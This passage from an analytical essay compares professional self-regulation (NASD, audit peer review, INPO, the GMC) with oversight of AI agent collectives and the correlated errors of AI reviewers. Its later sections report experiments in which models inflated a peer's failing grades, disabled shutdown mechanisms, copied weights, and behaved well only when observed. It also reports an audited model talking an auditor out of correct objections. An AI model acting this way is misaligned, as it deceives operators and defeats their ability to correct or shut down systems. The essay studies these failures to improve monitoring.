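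Members can also turn that power against their competitors. Tierney (2024) argues that today's pattern of bans in the securities industry is partly a legacy of old coalitions of brokers who wanted to control their markets, although he still considers such bans justified. The NASD's treatment of the small trading firms fits this argument. Those firms may well have broken rules, but the NASD paid far more attention to their offences than to the dealers' own.

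### Accountants reviewing accountants

American accountants instead had audit firms inspect each other. Under a programme that began in 1977, accountants from outside a firm tested whether it followed its own quality controls. A second programme looked into lawsuits over alleged audit failures by member firms. The Public Oversight Board (2002), which the profession funded, supervised both.

The reviews carried some information. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost clients after a critical one. Clients evidently thought the reviews distinguished good firms from bad, and a programme that praised every firm could not have had this effect. But the largest firms had few possible reviewers other than each other. In January 2002, weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced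 that Deloitte had reviewed Andersen's quality controls favourably.

The Public Oversight Board voted that same month to dissolve itself. In May, GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) reported on whether the profession had adopted an expert panel's proposals for strengthening self-regulation. Congress then replaced self-regulation for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, and only two of them may be accountants.

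According to Lennox and Pittman (2010), the PCAOB's new inspectors used the old peer reviews to decide which firms needed attention first, which is further evidence that the reviews had been useful. Although the new inspectors were more independent than the peer reviewers, clients learned less from their reports. The PCAOB publishes defects it finds in particular audits, but gives no overall rating and keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm corrects the problem within a year. A summary of the study on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance attributes the reports' lack of influence on clients to these omissions.

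Investors still seem to have benefited. *Public Audit Oversight*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, used the fact that inspections reached different auditors at different times. It found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after public oversight began, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. Both findings can be true if inspections improve audits generally without helping a client choose between audit firms. Both studies looked at how clients or investors reacted and did not directly measure whether the accounts were accurate.

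The PCAOB's inspection results were disputed in 2026. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reported better results for the six largest firms. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, credited the firms with meaningful progress. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimated a one in 14,000 chance that the fall in serious deficiencies at the four largest firms was random. The audits, the inspections or the regulator's attitude must have changed, and the PCAOB had not explained which.

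The published figures don't show whether firms' audits have improved or inspectors are missing more defects. If a quarter of audits have a serious defect and inspectors catch 80 per cent of them, they will report defects in 20 per cent of audits. That figure would fall to 10 per cent if firms halved the share of defective audits, or if inspectors caught only 40 per cent of defects instead of 80. Rechecking a sample of the same audits could show which had happened.

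Other changes at the PCAOB make the question more pressing. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. In June, the chairman outlined plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By late August, the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also invited more outside comment, including through the first public consultation on its agenda (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). These changes don't prove that inspectors have become lenient, but they do mean that replacing self-regulation with a public body isn't a permanent solution, because later leaders can change how strictly that body inspects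 firms.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared for their reputation, and their trade association in the United States responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and related matters. In its early years nobody from outside checked whether members kept these promises, and the association did not punish those who fell short.

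Using the emissions that plants have to report to the US government, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later found similarly poor results for pollution, but also that the programme reduced accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion at one plant damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas few people notice a slow rise in one company's emissions. The association has since required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

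Nuclear power offers the most encouraging example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, US electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on it *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other companies. It grades the plants, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account.

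Even INPO needed the government's power to close a plant before one company would listen to its criticism. It had warned managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years about poor practices, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives left.

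Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after INPO began. But the government also tightened its rules in that period and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO's inspections also missed a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers discovered it in 2002 during checks for cracks that the government had demanded.

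INPO doesn't publish its grades, and Rees thought this secrecy was part of the reason companies are open with its inspectors. The arrangement may work well for improving plants, but people who live near a reactor learn almost nothing from it and have to rely on the government. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of nine audit systems by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, describes a similar division of labour in nuclear cybersecurity, where plant staff help collect the evidence but public bodies judge it.

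### British doctors and lawyers

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered about 250 of his patients over more than two decades, according to the public inquiry into his crimes. His profession had an early warning in 1976, when a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to obtain a painkiller for himself. The General Medical Council (GMC), which decides who may practise medicine in Britain, let him continue.

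The murders left plenty of records. Shipman signed most of the death certificates himself. The law required a second doctor to sign for a cremation, but the second doctors generally relied on what Shipman told them. Nobody routinely compared the number of deaths among his patients with the numbers at other practices, although statisticians later showed that doing so could have raised suspicion years earlier. In 1998 a doctor at a neighbouring practice noticed the high number of deaths and told the coroner. The first police investigation found nothing wrong, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest.

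In 2004 the inquiry criticised the GMC for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. At the time, doctors elected most of its council. The Privy Council, which formally advises the Crown, now appoints the members after the GMC runs a selection process. Half the members are not doctors, and a separate tribunal decides disciplinary cases. Doctors must show every five years that they are fit to practise. The Professional Standards Authority oversees the GMC and can appeal to the courts against rulings it considers too lenient.

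Sir David Clementi's review of legal services in England and Wales, also published in 2004, found that the Law Society and the Bar Council had a conflict of interest much like the NASD's, because they both represented and regulated lawyers. Parliament made them hand regulation to separate bodies, created a Legal Services Board with a non-lawyer majority to oversee those bodies, and gave customers' complaints to an independent ombudsman. Neither profession's reform included a comparison group, so it is hard to say how much discipline has improved. Both governments and reviewers had concluded that a profession should not be the final judge of its own members.

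### What the more successful bodies had

Four conditions seem to matter when a profession or industry polices itself: a disaster caused by one member hurts the others, the governing body can exclude members, someone outside can step in, and inspectors verify what members tell them.

| Body | Shared exposure | Power to exclude | Outside overseer | Verified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASD before 1996 | Weak | Yes, under members' control | SEC, slow to act | Had the data, did not investigate |
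| Peer review of audit firms | Moderate | Yes | SEC, and a board the profession funded | Yes, by other firms |
| Responsible Care, early years | Strong for accidents, weak for pollution | Not used | None for the programme itself | No |
| INPO | Strong | Backed by the insurer and the regulator | Government regulator able to close plants | Yes, on site |
| GMC before the reforms | Weak | Yes, used sparingly | None until 2003 | Mostly after complaints |

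INPO is the only body here that met all four conditions, and it has the best record. But there are few cases, and they differ in many other ways, so this at most suggests that the conditions matter. The failures are more informative, because they show that one condition alone is not enough. The GMC could end a doctor's career but lacked the information to know when it should. The chemical companies shared a reputation, but many left the work of protecting it to others. Of the four conditions, the outside overseer has the best evidence behind it. The NASD's enforcement rose as soon as the SEC took an interest, while most of the NASD's other arrangements were still the same.

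### The same conditions in a collective of agents

Agents in a collective are heavily exposed to one another's failures. If one does something dangerous, the operator may shut down or retrain every agent that runs on the same model. Exposure influenced the electricity companies because their executives feared losing their plants, but an agent has an equivalent reason to act only if training has left it with a tendency to keep running or to protect the group's work. That tendency could lead it either to report a dangerous colleague or to help hide the evidence so that the operator doesn't intervene. The electricity companies had less to gain from hiding problems because government inspectors might find them anyway.

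Excluding an agent is technically easy, since an operator can stop it in seconds or let a reviewing agent do so. But if the operator then starts a new copy with the same model and instructions, that copy will probably make the same mistake in the same situation. Exclusion has to extend to whatever caused the fault, which may be the model, the instructions or a tool, and the other agents usually can't change these.

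Agents with the power to block others could also use it to enforce a bad habit, as Nasdaq's dealers did. Such a habit can form without any agreement, for instance if one agent writes in a shared file that a slow safety check is usually unnecessary and later agents follow the note. Reviewers that have learned the habit may then reject the work of an agent that still runs the check, because that agent takes longer than the others. An operator could look for such habits by comparing how agents work inside the collective with how copies of them work alone, much as the SEC compared Nasdaq with Instinet.

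The operator is the natural overseer, because it can examine anything the collective's own reviewers have approved. In the 2005 model, the threat of investigation alone is enough, because the association foresees it and adjusts. An AI agent whose weights are fixed will adjust only if its instructions mention the threat or its training has prepared it to respond to one. Operators should therefore expect to do a lot of actual checking. To customers and the public, the operator is itself an interested party, so its oversight doesn't replace an outsider's.

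A reviewing agent that reads only another agent's summary of its work is relying on the account of the agent it is reviewing, as the doctors who countersigned Shipman's cremation forms relied on his. It needs the underlying records. Each of Shipman's certificates looked plausible by itself and only the total was alarming, so someone also has to compare results across many tasks, which a reviewer that starts afresh with every task can't do.

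### An association of AI companies

AI companies share some of the risk that united the nuclear industry, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring strict laws or a shutdown for all of them. But American electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they lost no customers by helping a badly run plant elsewhere. AI companies compete directly, and a rival's embarrassing but harmless failure may bring them business. An association of AI companies would probably take catastrophic risks more seriously than everyday faults, just as Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution.

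Expulsion would have little effect if the expelled company could go on selling its models, so it would need consequences outside the association. For example, insurers, large customers or governments could require membership. As membership became more valuable, outsiders would have to watch more carefully how the association used its power, because established companies could write rules that they could easily afford to follow but that would ruin a small competitor.

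A government overseer would need enough skill to test AI models itself, or the companies would have no reason to fear that it would step in. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the model evaluations that matter most for safety, and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public supervision. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff for this. They compared how industries divide such work between public bodies and private auditors, but did not measure which division works best.

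Verification would be the hardest condition to meet. INPO can borrow inspectors from other electricity companies because those companies have few secrets to steal from one another. An engineer lent by one AI company to inspect another would see what the two compete over. Anthropic has already withheld much of METR's evidence from publication because it could help other developers. The association could employ its own inspectors and forbid them to pass on what they learn, but it would then have to decide how much to publish. If it kept its grades private, as INPO does, its members might become safer, but the public would have no more evidence of this than before.

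## When auditor and audited share a model

Many of the bodies described so far failed because their members had reasons not to look for faults or not to report them. A reviewing agent may have no such reason and still add little, because it misses the same faults as the agent it reviews. If the purchasing agent mistakes two copies of an invoice for separate orders because the scans look different, a reviewer on the same model may well make the same mistake and report in good faith that it found no faults.

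Shared misses lower c, the term in the surfacing probability formula for the chance that the auditor notices the fault. The auditor sees only the faults that the audited agent left in its work, so c depends on how often the auditor catches those faults rather than faults in general.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Let pA be the chance that the agent misses a fault and pB the chance that the reviewer misses it. If they miss faults independently, the chance that both miss it is pA·pB, which is 1 per cent when each misses 10 per cent of faults.

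To allow for dependence, count each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The covariance of the two scores is the amount by which the chance of a double miss exceeds pA·pB. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which for scores of this kind are √(pA(1−pA)) and √(pB(1−pB)). Rearranging gives

chance that both miss = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

With a 10 per cent miss rate on both sides, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

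A related formula applies to larger panels. The average score of n independent reviewers has a variance of p(1−p)/n, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n−1)ρ. A panel of n correlated reviewers is therefore as informative as a smaller panel of independent ones, whose size is

effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The miss rate cancels out, so the result is the same at 10 per cent as at any other rate.

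| Correlation ρ | Chance that both miss | Share of the agent's misses that the reviewer catches | Effective number in a panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 9 |
| 0.44 | 5% | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 1 |

A correlation of 0.44 between agents' errors is realistic for language models, and it gives a second reviewer little better than an even chance of catching what the first agent missed. As the panel grows, the effective number of independent reviewers approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.44 even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to less than 2.3 independent ones. This number measures only the precision of the panel's average, not the chance that a majority is right or that every reviewer misses the same fault.

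### Faults that defeat every copy

A power station may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but a flood could stop both. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that have a shared cause.

Ghanem and Al-Bander, who grade audits partly on how much technology the auditor shares with the auditee, apply this model to reviewers. They assume that with probability γ a fault is of a kind that every reviewer on the same model misses. This is a common-cause miss. Otherwise each reviewer misses the fault independently, with probability q. The chance that k reviewers all miss is then

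γ + (1 − γ)·q^k

The second part shrinks quickly as reviewers are added, but γ does not change. With a 10 per cent miss rate and a correlation of about 0.44, γ is about 4.6 per cent and q about 5.6 per cent. Common causes then account for 46 per cent of each reviewer's misses, a beta factor of 0.46. The expected factor under an international safety standard is roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of deliberately different design. In this model, adding a single reviewer whose misses were independent would leave 1 per cent of faults undetected, while any number of reviewers on the same model would leave at least about 4.6 per cent.

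Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, objected that the correlation between pairs of reviewers can't show that such a floor exists. Some faults may be harder to notice than others. Nearly every reviewer would miss the hardest ones, but each extra reviewer would still have some chance of catching them. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and give figures for a model of this kind with the same miss rate and correlation between pairs.

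| Number of reviewers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if some faults defeat every copy | All miss, if faults vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | Almost 0% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The last two columns are identical for two reviewers but differ for more. Data on pairs of reviewers therefore give only an upper limit on the floor, here 4.6 per cent, and the true floor could be zero. Finding it requires testing three or more reviewers on known faults. Whether a ninth copy is worth running depends on the floor, but under either model the second copy catches only about half of what the first missed.

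*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). Standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2 to 3 per cent. The result fits the idea of a floor on shared failure, even across companies. But 17 is a small count (the 95 per cent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent), and a wrong answer in the marking key would look the same as a problem that every model fails.

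### Programs written independently

Long before language models, engineers proposed running several separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote, on the assumption that different programmers make different mistakes. The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities work separately from one specification to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

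Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. The shared mistakes always involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

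Knight and Leveson suggested that parts of the problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. The testing explanation would also apply to agents, since the faults that reach an auditor have already passed whatever checks the agents run. However, the experiment covered only one problem, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines.

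In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Qwen models, in five agent systems and three programming languages. The agents wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of those 48 failed on the same test case in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most errors came from a few recurring bugs in places where the specification is hard or ambiguous.

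Voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed in 387 cases per million on average, and a vote among three programs failed in 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed in fewer than one case per million.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Chance is a low baseline, because some wrong answers would tempt anyone. But models agreed on wrong answers more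 often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture, which the questions alone can't explain. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. The researchers applied it to 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

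The figure of two effective votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges, from seven model families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

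The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8 per cent. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

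Some of these items are ambiguous, so a judge's "error" may be a defensible minority view. Ambiguity can't fully explain the result, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. On a task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number of votes was 1.99. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, so people also share errors, but less than the judges do.

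Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges, made from five small models with publicly downloadable weights and two kinds of prompt for each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

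Two better models can let fewer errors through even when their errors are more correlated. If two judges are each wrong in 8 per cent of cases, as these leading models were on average, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 5 per cent of cases. Two of the small models, each wrong in 34 per cent of cases with a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong in 16 per cent. But the second leading model is right in only about 40 per cent of the cases the first gets wrong, compared with 53 per cent for the second small model. As models improve, a clean report from a second model therefore adds less to a clean report from the first.

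These studies mostly compare different models, whereas a collective often consists of copies of one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares both cases on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of about 0.91 when the estimates came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. At 0.91, any number of copies is worth at most 1.1 independent estimators. Removing the suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5 per cent, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause. The exact figures may not carry over to audits, because the models were small and were estimating quantities rather than finding faults.

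Models from different companies overlap even more in their forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because every forecaster errs in the same direction when something unexpected happens. The human figure also comes from different questions.

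Confident agreement is not a reliable sign of correctness either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave, with high confidence, some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions. That test used only 46 questions.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Besides missing the same faults, a reviewer may rate work too highly because it resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Models with some of the weakest answers did this too, so the pattern isn't only strong models rightly ranking their own answers highly.

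Shared mistakes can produce such favouritism even if the judge does not know who wrote the answer. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if the judge would have given the same one. It also underrates models that are more accurate than itself, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B scored a smaller Qwen model at 71 per cent and a Llama model at 67 per cent, although the Llama model did ten percentage points better on a multiple-choice test.

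Familiar wording may also cause the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links the bias to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on coding tasks the bias remained even among the texts most predictable to the judge. It was stronger when the judge identified the work as its own, and it persisted when judges had to apply a list of specific criteria.

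Researchers dispute how much of the measured bias is real. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some of it comes from judges' uncertainty about which answer is right. To separate this uncertainty from bias, it compares each judgement with one in which the judge's own answer doesn't appear. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task without the usual differences in style and quality. The favouritism disappeared when judges weren't told who had made a selection. Judges scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

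An operator can act on this result by removing any mention of who did the work. The OpenAI team described earlier does the opposite when it tells an agent to review its own change, and that wording alone might make the review more lenient. But hiding the author may not be enough. In the medical study, explicit knowledge of which model wrote an answer did not explain the bias, and anonymity doesn't help a reviewer catch mistakes it shares with the author.

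### What makes a reviewer more independent

Rewording the reviewer's instructions hardly helps. Kohli tried different wording, a different order of labels and more randomness in the answers, and the effective number of judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Using a model from another family helps more, but the brand doesn't reliably predict how much. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as three Gemini models with one another. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the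 same text, and they face the same ambiguous instructions and hard cases.

Combining models of very different ability lowered the correlation much further, to 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Suppose an agent misses 10 per cent of faults. If a second leading model also misses 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.56, 6.0 per cent of faults escape both. If a small model that misses 34 per cent takes its place, with a correlation of 0.07, only 4.4 per cent escape both. The weaker reviewer is the better choice in this example, though it would probably raise many more false alarms. These correlations come from comparing responses, and nobody has shown that they hold for audits.

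The benefit also depends on how an operator combines the verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because it discarded correct answers that few models gave. An auditor can instead investigate any fault that even one reviewer reports. This keeps the benefit of a dissenting reviewer but takes more work, since someone has to check the false alarms.

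Fixed rule-based checks avoid the shared model. A short program can compare every invoice with the purchase order and the delivery receipt, and anyone who reruns it on the same data will get the same result. It would catch the duplicate payment in the earlier example no matter how the scans looked, as long as it had the correct order numbers. But if the purchasing agent extracted those numbers from the scans, the check would use the same wrong numbers.

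Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a rule-based check can share other things with the agent, such as the software that fetches the records. They cite a verification company that found 74 web addresses where its reading had stopped at exactly its own size limit. A check on those readings could be accurate and still cover only the beginning of each file. The person who wrote the rule may also have misunderstood the task in the same way as the person who instructed the agent. And a rule finds only the faults that somebody anticipated, so it can be used to match invoices but not to judge whether a supplier's explanation is plausible.

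A person who repeats the work from the original documents doesn't share the agent's model and can notice things that no rule covers. But people and models may find the same cases difficult. Kohli's judges tended to disagree more on items that divided the human annotators, although the link was modest. People are also slow, so they can repeat only a small part of what agents do. If ten of 10,000 invoices are duplicates and an accountant checks 50 at random, the accountant has about a 5 per cent chance of finding even one.

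To find faults that all the AI reviewers miss, people have to check some of the cases that every reviewer passed. In Kohli's main test, the reviewers were unanimous on 319 items, and on 29 of them they agreed on the wrong answer. Checking only the items on which they disagreed would have saved human time but missed all 29 errors. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was right on just 63 per cent of the disputed items.

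## Whether AI agents report one another

An agent may notice a fault in another agent's work and still not report it. Several experiments have tested reporting separately from noticing by showing a model a fault it could hardly miss and recording what it reported.

### Models that protected other models

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments by a University of California team under the computer scientist Dawn Song. The researchers placed a model in a fictional AI company and told it either to assess a second model or to manage the server files that held the second model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model. The first model learned from company documents that doing the task properly would lead the company to shut the second model down, and its prompt did not mention protecting anyone.

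The team tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All seven protected the other model in a significant share of trials, a behaviour the researchers call peer preservation. Models raised the other model's failing scores above the shutdown threshold, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied such a model's weights in up to 97 per cent. In some cases a model graded accurately when it had signs that people were watching, but leniently otherwise.

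*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of these models, describes the scenarios in more detail. In one, the model had to grade another agent's financial results from A to C. The accounts showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, which would trigger the shutdown. In another, the model marked 20 answers that the researchers had designed to fail. The researchers therefore knew the correct grades, and they compared grade inflation with a baseline to allow for ordinary marking errors.

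The company's files also rated the two agents' past cooperation at 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Protection generally increased with this rating, but Kahn reports that all seven models gave some protection even to uncooperative peers. The replication, with 50 runs per condition, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it retested Gemini 3 Flash, so the most striking figures may not describe the model as Google now runs it.

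The models mostly seem to have noticed the conflict, so the failure was in reporting (r) rather than noticing (c). When Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, it acknowledged the conflict and offered a justification in its written reasoning 99 per cent of the time.

Unlike the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. A refusal is inconvenient, but the operator knows that it has no assessment, whereas it could mistake an inflated score for an honest one.

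### Loyalty, role-play or the prompt

The researchers don't know why the models did this. According to Fortune (2026), they suggested the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Kahn adds that their paper considers role-play, patterns copied from human writing, and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. Peter Wallich, a researcher not involved in the work, calls the idea of solidarity "a bit too anthropomorphic" in AI News' *AI models lie, cheat and steal to protect other models* (2026).

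The replication tested the loyalty explanation by replacing the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models in this test protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, although a difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected with 50 runs per condition.

The prompt might also explain the behaviour. Google DeepMind found in March that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without such wording. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such wording. But the documents still described a colleague, a history of trust and a threat, which may be enough to lead a model to continue the story as a loyal colleague would.

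Other results from the replication make a single cause less likely. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected other models more, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protected them less. Across three stages of training the small model OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, but in later stages the model copied weights less often and more often behaved well only when observed. If larger models respond to training in the same way, a developer could remove the obvious forms of protection and leave those an auditor is less likely to see.

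These rates don't predict how often a reviewer would hide an ordinary coding error, because rejecting a code change doesn't usually lead to an agent being shut down. An operator can reduce the risk by not telling the reviewer what will happen to the agent under review. But agents may help one another even when none of them faces shutdown. On the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, over 90 per cent of 533 active agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, partly because of what Greenblatt calls a general inclination to help their "peers".

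### When the audited model answers back

Auditors commonly let the auditee respond to a finding because there may be an innocent explanation, but the auditee can also use the response to talk the auditor out of a correct finding. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a test of this on 150 borderline cases about purchasing, access permissions and the disclosures that accompany a new AI model. One model defended a decision that its evidence did not fully support. An auditing model gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, it then read the first model's reply before giving a final verdict.

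In one case, the first model proposed certifying a product that had passed its overall test but performed badly for some small businesses. The auditor correctly objected that the company's policy did not allow certification without disclosure or an approved remedy. The first model conceded that the evidence was incomplete, but suggested certifying the product with a caveat and testing it further later. Replies like this sometimes persuaded the auditor to approve.

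When the first model could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the model could reply, the auditor dropped a correct objection in 12 per cent of cases without receiving any new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence reduced this to 4 per cent. The numbers of cases are small, and even if the true rate without a reply were 12 per cent, a sample of 25 would contain no wrong approvals about 4 per cent of the time.

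Strange Loop Canon considers a rule that an auditor may withdraw an objection only if it receives evidence that answers the objection or explains why the objection no longer matters. The drawback is that a good argument can change an auditor's mind without adding any facts. An operator could instead keep the auditor's private verdict and show it to readers alongside the final one, so that they could at least see which objections had disappeared. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before and after corrections.

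An earlier paper, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), also found that models told to explain a wrong answer made it look right to both people and other models, often by reframing the question or selecting details that supported it.

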